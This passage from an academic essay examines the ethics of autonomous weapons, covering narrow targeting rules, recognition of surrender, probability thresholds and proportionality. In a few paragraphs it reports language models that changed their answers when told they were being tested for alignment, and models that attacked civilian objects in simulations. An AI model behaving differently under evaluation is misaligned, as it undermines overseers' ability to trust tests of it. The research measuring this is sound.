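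The first premise also needs to be read as the claim that nobody can write a list that is both short enough to be useful and good enough to trust in every situation. Taken literally, it is false of any real weapon, because a finite list could cover every situation the machine can tell apart. If a munition's sensors produce 20 yes-or-no readings, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and for each one there is presumably a right policy, either to strike or to hold fire. A table of those policies would be a complete list, but somebody would have to judge more than a million rows, and one more reading would double the number.

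### Machines that learn from cases

Nobody would fill in such a table by hand. In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to fit a large set of examples and extends the pattern to new ones, so the programmer need not state any moral principles. Philosophical Disquisitions makes this objection to the second premise, and adds that a machine might one day emulate a human brain. The objection is a good one because "list" means a list of moral rules in the first premise, but the second premise is true only if it means a list of computing instructions, such as "multiply these two numbers". A machine could follow those instructions without containing any list of moral rules.

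Bellaby argues that a learned system is still bound by its programming, however many layers of learned behaviour separate it from its creators. That is a reason to hold the creators responsible, but it does not show that the system's verdicts must be worse than a person's. Purves and his co-authors concede that a machine could conceivably emulate moral judgement, but they doubt that one will. This is partly because judgement may require consciousness or practical wisdom, and partly because the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that no set of instructions could reproduce people's tacit knowledge.

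Early attempts to learn ethics from cases were modest. Nallur describes medical software that derived general rules from training cases and advised a nurse, who could ignore it. Its designers never tested it with human users. A system that learns from rewards can respond only to what it observes, and somebody has to decide what to reward.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are a better test of Dreyfus's scepticism because they have learned from vast amounts of human writing and can respond to a case described in ordinary words. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 requests for help with violations of humanitarian law, such as targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests, and the best refused over 98 per cent. But all the requests were for overt violations,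 which take little judgement to recognise.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used harder cases. Its 136 anonymised scenarios came from conflicts since 1945 and included dilemmas such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings. Military law experts annotated them. Of the nine models tested, the leading closed-source ones mostly stayed within the law. Small models suited to battlefield hardware had violation rates of up to nearly 70 per cent, which is a problem for munitions that must run a model on board. Models broke the law less often when they reasoned explicitly before answering. The benchmark measures compliance with the law, so a model could do well on it and still judge badly where the law permits something immoral. A later section discusses *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of language models' targeting decisions.

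A model can also reach a respectable answer for reasons unrelated to the case. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to order a full-scale war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each scenario set five factors to either low or high, including the probability of success and the number of civilian victims. Half of the requests began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

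That sentence reduced the models' average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. It also reduced the number of models influenced most by the probability of success, which had been 17 of the 20, and civilian victims became the largest influence on 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success. Once Chupilkin allowed for the narrower spread of scores, the average weight they gave to civilians did not clearly increase.

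The models were sensitive to context, as McDowell and Dancy think moral judgement should be, but they responded to whether they were being tested, which has no bearing on whether a war is justified. The experiment was about starting wars rather than choosing targets, and it provides little evidence of how the models would handle a detailed case. Still, it shows an advantage of fixed rules, which give the same verdict in a test as in the field if the sensor readings are the same.

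### Whether the weapon needs moral judgement

The remaining premise, that whoever acts in war must be capable of moral judgement, may be the easiest to reject. A machine without moral judgement might still do better than a person who has it, as in Arkin's argument from better conduct. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a soldier of sound judgement who attacks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time and a machine that does so 5 per cent of the time. Purves and his co-authors reply that fighters must also act for the right moral reasons, as discussed in a later section.

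Human soldiers often act on simplified orders too. A gunner forbidden to fire within 500 metres of a clinic does not weigh each case, and nobody thinks this makes him unfit to fight. However, he can refuse an order or call his superior when the order plainly does not fit the situation, whereas a munition cannot. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies more radically that people misuse the term "decision making" by applying it to autonomous weapons. On that view, it makes little sense to demand moral judgement from them. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* answers that the machines still deserve scrutiny because they transform the role of the human decision-makers. If the machine has no judgement, those people must exercise all of it before launch, so they need a rule they can vouch for in advance.

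Such a rule does not have to capture the whole of morality, because the coded set C only has to lie inside the permissible set P. Even if nobody can describe the boundary of P, somebody may be able to describe a region well inside it. Similarly, a surveyor can mark out a square field in the middle of an island whose coastline is too jagged for any formula.

For the radar munition, the commander might write a deliberately narrow rule. Strike only if:

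- the signal matches a type of military radar that operates without a crew and that no civilian uses;
- the signal comes from inside a particular 2 km by 2 km box, where a reconnaissance drone has just searched and found nobody;
- no more than 15 minutes have passed since that search.

In every other case, the munition holds fire.

| What the munition finds | Is a strike in P? | What the narrow rule does |
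|---|---|---|
| An uncrewed military radar in the box, after 5 minutes | Yes, if the war effort it serves is a legitimate target | Allows the strike |
| The weather radar | No | Blocks it: wrong signal, outside the box |
| The military radar with the surrendered crew | No, on most views | Blocks it: wrong type, outside the box |
| The military radar near the clinic | Disputed | Blocks it: outside the box |
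| An uncrewed military radar in empty country, 1 km outside the box | Often yes | Blocks it, at a military cost |
| An uncrewed military radar in the box, after 40 minutes | Often yes | Blocks it, at a military cost |

The box covers 4 of the 100 square kilometres, and 15 minutes is an eighth of the original two-hour mission, so many legitimate targets will fall outside these limits. But nobody has to define surrender or proportionality for the munition, because none of the three conditions contains a moral term. The commander uses her moral judgement beforehand, when she decides that any strike meeting all three would be permissible.

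Nallur calls a system "ethically complete" if it can deal ethically with every situation, including ones its designer did not foresee. The narrow rule does not aim for completeness and only requires that the few strikes it permits are right. Even Sparrow, who opposes these weapons, accepts in *Robots and respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in specific restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged. This reply does not refute the claim about codifying morality, but it makes that claim much less important for a weapon with a narrow task. It is of little use for a machine meant to replace an infantryman in a crowded town, where a rule narrow enough to be safe might hardly ever let the machine fire.

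### Unforeseen exceptions and the cost of holding fire

Even the narrow rule can permit a wrongful strike. Ten minutes after the drone's search, a family fleeing the fighting may drive into the box, or a truce may begin and the radar may start guiding an evacuation flight. All three conditions would still hold. The commander can add conditions for these cases, but McDowell's argument applies to short lists of conditions as well as long ones. A later section describes logics in which exceptions override general rules, but somebody still has to state the exceptions.

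Limits on time and place also reduce the risk from exceptions nobody has thought of. Suppose each minute carries a 0.1 per cent chance that something unforeseen makes a strike in the box wrong. Over 15 minutes the chance is about 1.5 per cent, and over two hours it is about 11 per cent. The commander can therefore make it likely that C lies inside P, but she cannot guarantee it. Someone who thinks permissibility depends on the available evidence could say that the strike stays in P as long as the commander could not have known about the family. This argument is less convincing if she could have fitted the weapon with an abort link and chose not to.

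Holding fire can also be wrong. Suppose an uncrewed enemy radar 1 km outside the box is guiding missiles towards an evacuation aircraft with 100 people aboard. Nobody is near the radar, and only the munition can reach it in time. Striking it is plausibly a duty, so the strike is the only action in P. The rule blocks the strike, so C contains only holding fire and no longer lies inside P. To avoid this, the rule would have to account for when people are owed protection, and deciding that takes the kind of judgement that the narrow rule was meant to make unnecessary.

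How much this matters depends on what else the commander has available. If a crewed aircraft could destroy the radar in time, the munition can safely do nothing, because people can still carry out the duty. But if she sent the aircrews home because the munition was cheaper, her narrow rule leaves the passengers unprotected.

Whether holding fire is a safe default also depends on the moral theory. A strict consequentialist considers 100 deaths equally bad whether a weapon causes them or fails to prevent them, while people who believe in side constraints usually think that killing is worse than letting die. For them, holding fire is a much safer default in attack, but it is less safe in defence, since a gun that protects a hospital from incoming rockets does no good if it doesn't fire.

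### Minimally-just weapons

A short list can also stop wrongful strikes that people have ordered. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose that people should choose targets in the usual way, and that the weapon should refuse an order if it unexpectedly detects something protected, such as a red cross, the known location of a hospital or a signal of surrender. They call this *minimally-just* autonomy, or MinAI. In *maximally-just* autonomy, or MaxAI, the machine reasons about everything that is permissible, including proportionality. They regard Arkin's ethical governor as the most advanced prototype of MaxAI.

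Galliott and Scholz expect the minimal kind to introduce fewer fatal errors because it needs only a narrow set of hard-coded constraints and less interpretation. They also want it added to existing weapons to prevent strikes such as a missile hitting a Red Cross facility or a guided bomb hitting a bridge as a passenger train crosses it.

A minimally-just weapon blocks a short list of strikes and carries out every other order, whereas the narrow radar rule permits a short list and blocks everything else. If O is the set of strikes that people order and F is the set that the weapon recognises as forbidden, then C is O without F. C lies inside P only if F includes every wrongful strike in O.

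Suppose 6 of every 100 ordered strikes are wrongful, 4 of those 6 would hit something with a protective sign, and the weapon recognises such signs 90 per cent of the time. On average, it prevents 3.6 wrongful strikes and carries out the other 2.4. That is a considerable gain, and it doesn't require writing all of moral judgement as rules. But a weather radar displays no protective sign, so a munition that mistook one for a military radar would still destroy it.

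Enemies may also try to exploit the weapon's refusals by painting a red cross on a missile launcher. Galliott and Scholz class this as perfidy, the unlawful abuse of protected status, and suggest checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross. Because the weapon reacts only to *unexpected* signs, a commander can still order the strike after concluding that a cross is fake, even if that conclusion is wrong.

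Altered markings can also mislead image-recognition software. Galliott and Scholz cite an experiment in which software identified every altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed sign. In another experiment they cite, a system had to locate the signs in the scene first, and it identified them all correctly. They find the second result encouraging but say more research is needed.

The weapon's sensors must also be able to detect the sign. In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) point out that people often launch autonomous weapons from far away and may be unable to notice an emblem at the point of impact. They propose an emblem that works across several frequencies. The radar munition has only a radio receiver, so a painted cross would not protect against it, but a radio beacon might.

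Better recognition would not help where lethal action is a duty, as it may be when the radar threatens the evacuation aircraft. Galliott and Scholz concede that a maximally-just weapon has the advantage here, since a minimally-just one can only refuse. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) repeats the distinction and warns that a maximal system may not meet the human-based judgements that the law requires. Most civilians also carry no emblem. The law protects a farmer mending a fence beside the radar, but he displays nothing that the weapon could recognise.

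## Who may be attacked, and how certain the weapon must be

The principle of distinction forbids aiming an attack at a civilian, such as a farmer, even if he has no emblem. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, critics' core objection to autonomous weapons is that software lacks the judgement to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones reliably.

Changes in people's status during a war make the task even harder. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British non-profit Article 36, explains that civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Combatants gain protection when they fall into enemy hands, when wounds or sickness leave them defenceless, or when they clearly express an intention to surrender. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not protected.

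### Status and responsibility

Under the law, whether someone may be attacked depends mainly on their status. The enemy may attack a soldier who is asleep or peeling potatoes, because he belongs to the armed forces. His uniform is only evidence of that membership, so he is still a target if he takes off his jacket to mend a generator. A farmer does not become a target by wearing an army-surplus coat.

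McMahan and many other philosophers instead judge who may be attacked by who is responsible for an unjustified threat. The philosopher Helen Frowe describes a widely accepted account on which a person may be attacked only if they are sufficiently responsible for the threat and harming them is a necessary and proportionate way to avert it.

Suppose the radar serves an unjust war. A status-based theory permits attacking the conscript who cooks for its crew, but not the civilian engineer who designed its tracking software. Under a responsibility-based theory, the engineer may bear more responsibility than the cook, but she is probably still not liable to be killed, because killing her now would avert no harm.

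Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, argues that McMahan's approach has trouble setting how much responsibility is "sufficient" for liability. A low threshold would make many civilians who support the war liable, while a high one would exempt many ordinary soldiers. Neither result fits the common judgement that only combatants may be intentional targets.

Status is much easier to code than liability. A machine can sometimes find evidence that someone belongs to an armed force, such as a type of vehicle or a military signal, but no sensor can measure how responsible an army cook is for a war. Someone who thinks liability should decide who may be attacked will still regard a status rule as a rough substitute for the right one.

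### When protection changes

A villager who carries missiles to a launcher takes a direct part in hostilities, and the enemy may attack him while he does so. When he goes home, he is protected again. A weapon that recognises his face from yesterday's surveillance film must therefore also establish what he is doing now before it attacks.

Wounds create a similar problem. Attackers may kill a sleeping radar operator but must spare one whom an earlier blast has knocked unconscious, and a thermal camera shows both as warm bodies that do not move.

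*Dual-use* objects serve both civilians and the military, like a power station that supplies a radar and a clinic. Under the law, such an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances. The harm to the clinic then becomes a matter of proportionality. The station's status may change if the radar switches to its own generator, but nobody can see that change from the station's outline.

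Language models have handled this sort of choice badly in simulations. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 as agents, and counted attacks on dual-use targets separately from attacks on civilian ones. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. These are older, general-purpose models that nobody had adapted for military use. They chose their targets from descriptions, so their mistakes did not come from failing to see what a target was.

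Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether he is one. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article specifies how much doubt is needed. If the slightest doubt counted, almost no attack would be lawful, so whoever programs these rules into a weapon has to choose a threshold.

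The presumption also does not protect the surrendered radar crew, because nobody doubts that they are soldiers. Their protection comes from Article 41, which covers anyone who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight.

### Surrendering to a munition

Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, grants that machines can already tell a tank from a car. They might also pick out enemy infantry, for instance by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. It is much harder for them to recognise that a soldier has dropped his weapon, left cover and put up his hands.

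The signs of surrender also vary. A tank crew reverses the turret, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the vehicle. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. Aircraft fighting each other have no widely agreed way to surrender. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. Soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves under enemy control. They also intend the enemy to notice this, and they intend to make it unreasonable for the enemy not to notice.

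Some people feign surrender, which is a form of perfidy. If a weapon accepted every raised hand as surrender, its targets could raise their hands whenever it approached and resume firing when it left, but a weapon with too strict a test would kill people who meant to surrender.

A munition also cannot take prisoners. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, a guide from a Geneva centre for security governance, divides surrender into an attempt, a processing stage and completion, and a munition cannot do the processing. Sparrow thinks the crew may take up arms again if no troops come to collect them within a reasonable time, but both sides might then come to regard every surrender to a machine as a trick. He does not think a weapon's inability to accept surrender permits it to ignore one.

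The radar crew's one option is to switch off the radar, since the munition attacks only what transmits. The commander's aircraft are also safer while the radar is off. Sparrow makes the same point about weapons that attack only units that are firing. Enemy troops would learn to stop firing when one came near, and this would not be perfidy. But the radar crew have to know that the munition is overhead and what it targets. It will kill them if they walk out with their hands up but leave the radar running.

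Sparrow also considers radio beacons that signal surrender. Armies could fit them to ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, and presumably to radar trucks, but he finds it wildly implausible that insurgents would carry them. Beacons would solve the problem completely only if states agreed that no other way of surrendering to a machine counts, which would be disastrous for soldiers whose beacon was broken or lost.

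Sparrow thinks the most promising solution is to use the weapons only where surrender is rare or easy to recognise. Elsewhere, much depends on how long the weapon operates by itself. A heavyweight torpedo may run for up to forty minutes. If the enemy ship surrenders in that time, Sparrow calls its destruction a tragedy but not a war crime, because the captain could check before firing that the ship had not surrendered. He describes such a weapon as on a "tight leash". A weapon on a "long leash" searches a wide area for targets that nobody has looked at individually. The radar munition, which operates for two hours over 100 square kilometres, is closer to this.

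Sparrow suggests that launching a weapon may amount to attacking everything it might strike. If so, the chance of attacking someone who has surrendered grows with the number of possible targets, however good the weapon's sensors are. He is undecided about weapons given wide freedom to act after launch. They may be acceptable if the chance of hitting a surrendered target is low enough, but it still seems wrong to him to launch a weapon that might strike months later whether or not its target had surrendered.

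Sparrow distinguishes three standards for how rarely a machine must make mistakes. It could match soldiers as they actually behave, match soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or come close to perfection. Lucas (2013), in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, defends the least demanding standard under the name "Arkin test", which requires machines to do demonstrably at least as well as people performing similar tasks in similar circumstances. Sparrow replies that we already expect soldiers to do better than their average record, and that using a robot does not reduce what an army owes to enemy troops who have surrendered.

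### A threshold for one attack

All these standards concern performance over many cases. The munition also needs a rule for how to respond to the signal it is receiving now, and decision theory provides a simple one.

Let *p* be the probability that the target is legitimate. Sparing a legitimate target has a cost *b*, such as the danger to aircraft from a radar that survives. Killing a protected person has a cost *c*. Holding fire has an expected cost of *pb*, and attacking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*. Attacking is therefore better when

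*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, when *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

If killing a protected person is 19 times as bad as sparing a legitimate target, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99.

The formula assumes that a target is either wholly legitimate or wholly protected, so it leaves out harm to the patients next door. It gives no weight to the death of a legitimate target, unless *b* already allows for it. It also assumes that the munition must attack now or never. If the munition can circle for another ten minutes and get a better reading, waiting may be best even when *p* is 0.97. Above all, the formula assumes that *b* and *c* can be measured on the same scale.

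People who believe in side constraints reject this last assumption. Suppose the emitter is either a military radar about to guide a missile towards an aircraft with 100 passengers, or the weather radar with two staff inside. If the passengers' lives make *b* 19 times as large as *c*, the threshold falls to 0.05. Under the formula, the munition should then strike even when the target is 94 per cent likely to be the weather radar. A consequentialist may accept this, since a 6 per cent chance of saving 100 people is worth six lives in expectation. A side-constraint theorist will say that the staff have a right not to be killed, and that the number of passengers does not make them legitimate targets. She cannot express this view by making *c* infinite, because the threshold would then be 1 and the munition could never fire.

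### Base rates

Suppose a manufacturer reports that the munition's classifier recognises 95 per cent of military radars (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 95 per cent of other emitters (its specificity). When the classifier reports a military radar, *p* also depends on what share of the emitters in the area are military radars, so it need not be 0.95.

Suppose 1,000 emitters have signals that roughly match the target profile, but only 50 are real targets. On average, the classifier correctly identifies 47.5 of the 50 and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the other 950, which is also 47.5. Half of its positives are false, so *p* is 0.5.

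| Real targets among matching emitters | Probability that a positive is a real target |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |

The enemy can lower the base rate by switching off its radars. If it learns that the munition is coming and shuts down 40 of the 50 military radars, the classifier will pick out 9.5 real targets and the same 47.5 false ones. *p* then falls to about 0.17, so the risk to civilians from each attack is highest when the intended targets are hiding.

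A better classifier could raise *p* to 0.95, but with 5 per cent real targets and the same sensitivity, it would need to reject about 99.74 per cent of the other emitters. A second sensor could also help. If a camera is as accurate as the radio receiver and makes its mistakes independently, a positive from both raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.95, but the second positive adds little if both sensors tend to make the same mistakes. The commander could also limit the search to places where military radars are common. A later section discusses such limits on place and time.

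### Twenty attacks

Suppose the commander solves this problem, and every attack really is 95 per cent certain. She sends twenty munitions, and each makes one attack. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. On average, one of the twenty attacks will be wrongful.

She could instead limit the risk across the whole mission. To keep the chance of any wrongful attack down to 5 per cent, each of the twenty attacks would need a certainty of about 99.74 per cent. If she required only 95 per cent, she could allow just one attack.

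The chance of at least one wrongful attack is not always the best measure. If all twenty munitions run the same software, and an unusual signal would fool either all of them or none, that chance is only 5 per cent. But such a signal would cause twenty wrongful attacks, so the average number of wrongful attacks is still one.

### Absolute constraints under uncertainty

The twenty attacks raise a deeper problem for a theory with absolute constraints. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) imagine a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill several people. Someone can save them only by shooting him, but does not know whether he is causing it on purpose. If killing people who pose a threat unintentionally is absolutely banned, how likely must it be that the skier means to kill before shooting him is permissible?

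Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three possible views on how much risk of violating an absolute constraint is acceptable. The first allows no risk, which rules out almost every action. The second forbids an act only when it is certain to violate the constraint, so the constraint hardly ever applies. The third sets a threshold, such as a 6 per cent risk, above which no benefit can justify the act.

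On this last view, the commander may launch twenty munitions one at a time, each with a 5 per cent risk of a wrongful attack. But if she launches all twenty with a single command, that act has a 64 per cent risk and is absolutely forbidden. It is hard to believe that giving twenty commands instead of one could make the difference. Huemer's general objection is that two acts can each be permissible, whether or not she does the other, while doing both is not.

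The commander might reply that the threshold applies to everything she does, so that each launch uses up part of her allowance of risk. Huemer objects that this would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice, because a country that holds millions of trials will almost certainly punish someone innocent, however cautious each jury is. If each person instead has a separate allowance, one jury may need more certainty than another because of how its members voted in an earlier case. Similarly, a commander who had already fired nineteen munitions would need to be surer of her next target than a colleague who had just arrived, even though the people at risk would be no different.

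Another reply limits the risk to each individual, because rights belong to particular people. If the targets are all different people, nobody in the example faces more than a 5 per cent risk of a wrongful attack, so for any one of them twenty launches may be no worse than one. But Huemer shows that such a limit cannot be enough. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent, and a soldier can end a war in one of two ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent noncombatant. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10 per cent risk, so the rule permits destroying the city and forbids the shooting.

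Huemer's own solution is to give every constraint a large but finite weight. If a violation that is certain to occur counts against an act with weight *W*, one with probability *p* counts with weight *p* × *W*. This removes the conflict between one attack and twenty. If *c* equals 19*b*, twenty attacks at 95 per cent certainty will on average hit 19 legitimate targets, worth 19*b* in total, and one protected person, which counts 19*b* against the mission. The two amounts balance for the mission, as they do for each attack. As long as the attacks do not affect one another, a limit on each gives the same answer as a limit on all of them.

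*In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) also favours decision theory. It argues that a standard for killing like the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal trials faces insurmountable obstacles. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* argues that people who believe in duties and constraints can still accept simple decision theory. They can make *c* much larger than a consequentialist would, because they think killing is worse than letting die. *Axiological absolutism and risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) defends a similar approach even for those who think that no number of mild headaches could outweigh a life.

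Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, objects that finite weights give up most of what made such theories distinctive. He tries to defend the threshold by deriving it. Suppose killing a protected person is worse than any other outcome, and sparing one when duty requires it is better than any other. If the target is at least as likely to be protected as not, then for every level of value, holding fire is at least as likely as attacking to produce an outcome at least that good, and for some levels it is more likely. Someone who cares about doing better rather than worse therefore has no reason to attack. In the simplest case, the threshold is exactly 0.5.

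This argument forbids the munition to attack on a single positive when 5 per cent of emitters are real targets, because *p* is then 0.5. But it doesn't forbid an attack at 0.51, and a weapon that killed protected people in 49 per cent of its attacks would be appalling. Tarsney's threshold is useful as a minimum, but requiring 95 per cent certainty needs a further justification.

Some philosophers look for an approach that relies less on probabilities. Tenenbaum's *Action, Deontology, and Risk* offers an alternative to theories in which constraints interact with probabilities. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, distinguishes two ways of thinking about risk, one of which concerns what would normally happen. If the munition's profile matches a common weather radar, a strike on one needs no special explanation, even if such radars are rare in the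 area. A mistake that could happen only through a freak fault would need one. This distinction gives the engineers a reason to fix known confusions first, but it doesn't give the commander a limit on how many freak faults to accept.

There is a strong practical reason to limit the total risk of an autonomous weapon's mission as well as the risk of each attack. A soldier who fires twenty times can stop after his first mistake, but a commander who launches an autonomous weapon may make only one decision, which leads to all twenty attacks. She should therefore be able to justify the total risk at launch. Each attack still needs its own limit, because a mission could stay within its total while including a strike on a target that was probably a clinic. Superiors would also have to add up the risks across missions, because commanders could otherwise evade the mission limit by dividing a large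 operation into many small ones.

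## When harm to civilians is excessive or unnecessary

A munition that never mistakes a weather radar for a military one can still kill patients in the clinic beside its target. These deaths are not intended, and a later section covers why it should matter whether a death is intended or only foreseen. The law and most ethical theories allow some such deaths, within two limits. Proportionality forbids harm that is too great for what the attack achieves, and necessity forbids harm that the attacker could have avoided. People often confuse the two, but an attack can satisfy either one and violate the other.

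### The legal rules

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) calls the essence of this rule uncontroversial. The rule applies to what the attacker expects, so a reckless strike can break it even if nobody happens to die, and a careful strike may not break it even if it causes more civilian harm than expected.

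The rule compares the harm and the advantage expected from a specific attack, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Chatham House Report on Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* explains. With an autonomous weapon, it may be unclear what counts as one attack. Suppose the commander launches three munitions with a single command. Two will hit isolated radars and harm no civilians, but the third will hit the radar near the clinic and probably kill five patients. If the launch is one attack, it will probably kill five civilians to destroy three radars, which may look acceptable. If each strike is a separate attack, the third will probably kill five civilians to destroy one radar. Unless each strike has to pass the test by itself, she could justify a disproportionate strike by grouping it with strikes that harm no civilians.

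Article 57 also requires attackers to take precautions. Where feasible, they must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive.

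The duty to cancel is especially hard to fulfil with the radar munition. If a bus full of patients reaches the clinic ten minutes after launch, a pilot might see it and turn away, but the munition can detect only radio signals. The commander therefore needs someone to watch the clinic and a link to call off the strike. Whether such a link is feasible may depend on what the manufacturer built years earlier. The ICRC holds that the law requires people to assess each attack in its specific context, and that autonomous weapons make this difficult.

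### Which goods and harms count

Just war theory can forbid a tactic even when it would have the best outcome, but some of its conditions depend on consequences, as Hurka (2014) points out in *Proportionality and Necessity*. Hurka doesn't count every good consequence. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, quotes his view that damage to the world's economy counts against a war, whereas a boost to the economy does not count in its favour. Hurka was writing about the decision to go to war, but the idea also makes sense for a single strike. If destroying the radar would impress foreign buyers of the munition, the commander may not weigh the resulting sales against the patients' deaths, but if the explosion would also burn a farmer's crops, that loss counts against the strike.

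McMahan, in *Proportionality and Just Cause* (2014), also excludes whatever an aggressor gains by succeeding, in line with his view that an unjust side has almost no good to weigh against the harm it does. The law instead counts military advantage, which either side can gain from a strike. An officer might be able to give a machine a rough figure for military advantage, but she could not work out a figure for the good that counts morally from military information alone.

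### Three ways to attack the radar

Suppose the clinic is busier than in the earlier example, and the commander has one munition left. She can use its full or reduced charge, or order it to wait until the radar truck drives away from the clinic, though the truck may not move before the munition runs out of fuel. Let *V* be the value of destroying the radar and *h* the badness of one civilian death. The figures are invented and leave out the crew.

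| Option | Chance of destroying the radar | Expected civilian deaths | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full charge, at once | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9*V* − 2*h* |
| B: reduced charge, at once | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7*V* − 0.3*h* |
| C: full charge, only if the truck drives away | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6*V* |

None of the three options is better than another at both destroying the radar and sparing civilians. To choose between them, the commander must decide how much one aim matters relative to the other.

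An option passes a simple proportionality test if its expected good is at least as great as its expected harm. Option A passes if 0.9*V* ≥ 2*h*, that is, if *V* is at least about 2.2*h*. But A is better than B only if 0.9*V* − 2*h* > 0.7*V* − 0.3*h*, that is, if *V* is greater than 8.5*h*. B is better than C only if *V* is greater than 3*h*.

If *V* is 5*h*, then A is worth 2.5*h*, B is worth 3.2*h* and C is worth 3*h*. A passes the proportionality test even though it is the worst of the three, because that test compares A only with doing nothing. Necessity compares it with the commander's other options. Choosing A over B raises the chance of destroying the radar by 0.2 and adds 1.7 expected deaths. If *V* is between 2.2*h* and 8.5*h*, A is better than doing nothing but worse than B. Software that checked only proportionality would let the munition carry out A.

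Conversely, if *V* is 2*h* and neither B nor C is possible, A is the least harmful way of destroying the radar but is disproportionate.

The law forbids "excessive" harm, which may not mean the same as harm that outweighs the good. If harm is excessive only when it is more than twice the good, A passes once *V* reaches about 1.1*h*, so even more strikes are proportionate but unnecessary. If the good must be at least three times the harm, A passes only once *V* reaches about 6.7*h*, which is still below 8.5*h*.

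A common statement of necessity, that an attacker must cause no more harm than her aim requires, does not settle the choice, because the harm required depends on how she describes her aim. If she aims for a 90 per cent chance of destroying the radar, only A is enough, but if she would settle for 60 per cent, C is enough. She needs a version of the principle under which the extra chance of success must justify each extra death.

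With a second munition, the commander could try C first and use A only if C failed. If the chances stay the same, the radar is destroyed with a probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, with 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 expected deaths. This plan is better than using A alone on both counts, so the commander can choose between them without an exchange rate. Precautions often make the hard comparison unnecessary by adding an option like this. A program that assessed each strike separately would miss the plan unless it was designed to consider sequences.

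### Minimal force against soldiers

In ethics, necessity also protects soldiers. It requires each attack to use minimal force, much as Blanchard and Taddeo's list requires states to exhaust the alternatives before going to war. If jamming the radar would work as well as attacking it, the commander should jam it and spare the crew. Article 57's duty to minimise incidental harm would not require this, because it protects only civilians.

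Lawyers disagree about whether the law goes further. Reeves and Thurnher (2013) accept that soldiers must respect an effective and unambiguous surrender, but they reject an ICRC interpretation that, as they read it, requires giving enemies a chance to surrender before an attack. They think such a duty may belong in law enforcement but not in the law of war. Even if they are right about the law, killing a soldier may still be morally wrong when capturing him would be just as easy.

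Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that a claimed benefit of these weapons, keeping their own side's soldiers out of danger, can make lethal force unnecessary. If no soldiers are at risk, a machine can often wait or use a weapon that does not kill. This argument is strong when a ground robot has cornered a lone soldier and troops can come and collect him. It is weaker for the radar munition, whose purpose is to protect aircrews. If jamming the radar would leave them in more danger, the commander again has to weigh one risk against another.

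### What experts think is excessive

If experts agreed on how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies, a programmer could use their answer. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether experts apply the proportionality principle reliably. It examined how far they agreed, whether they responded to the military value of the target, and whether irrelevant details influenced them, since no experiment can establish which answer is morally correct. The fullest account of the numbers is a research report in Hebrew, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019).

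The 1,483 participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and a representative sample of 960 people in the United States. Nearly 70 per cent of the academics considered themselves qualified to join an official investigation, and 62 per cent of the officers had combat experience.

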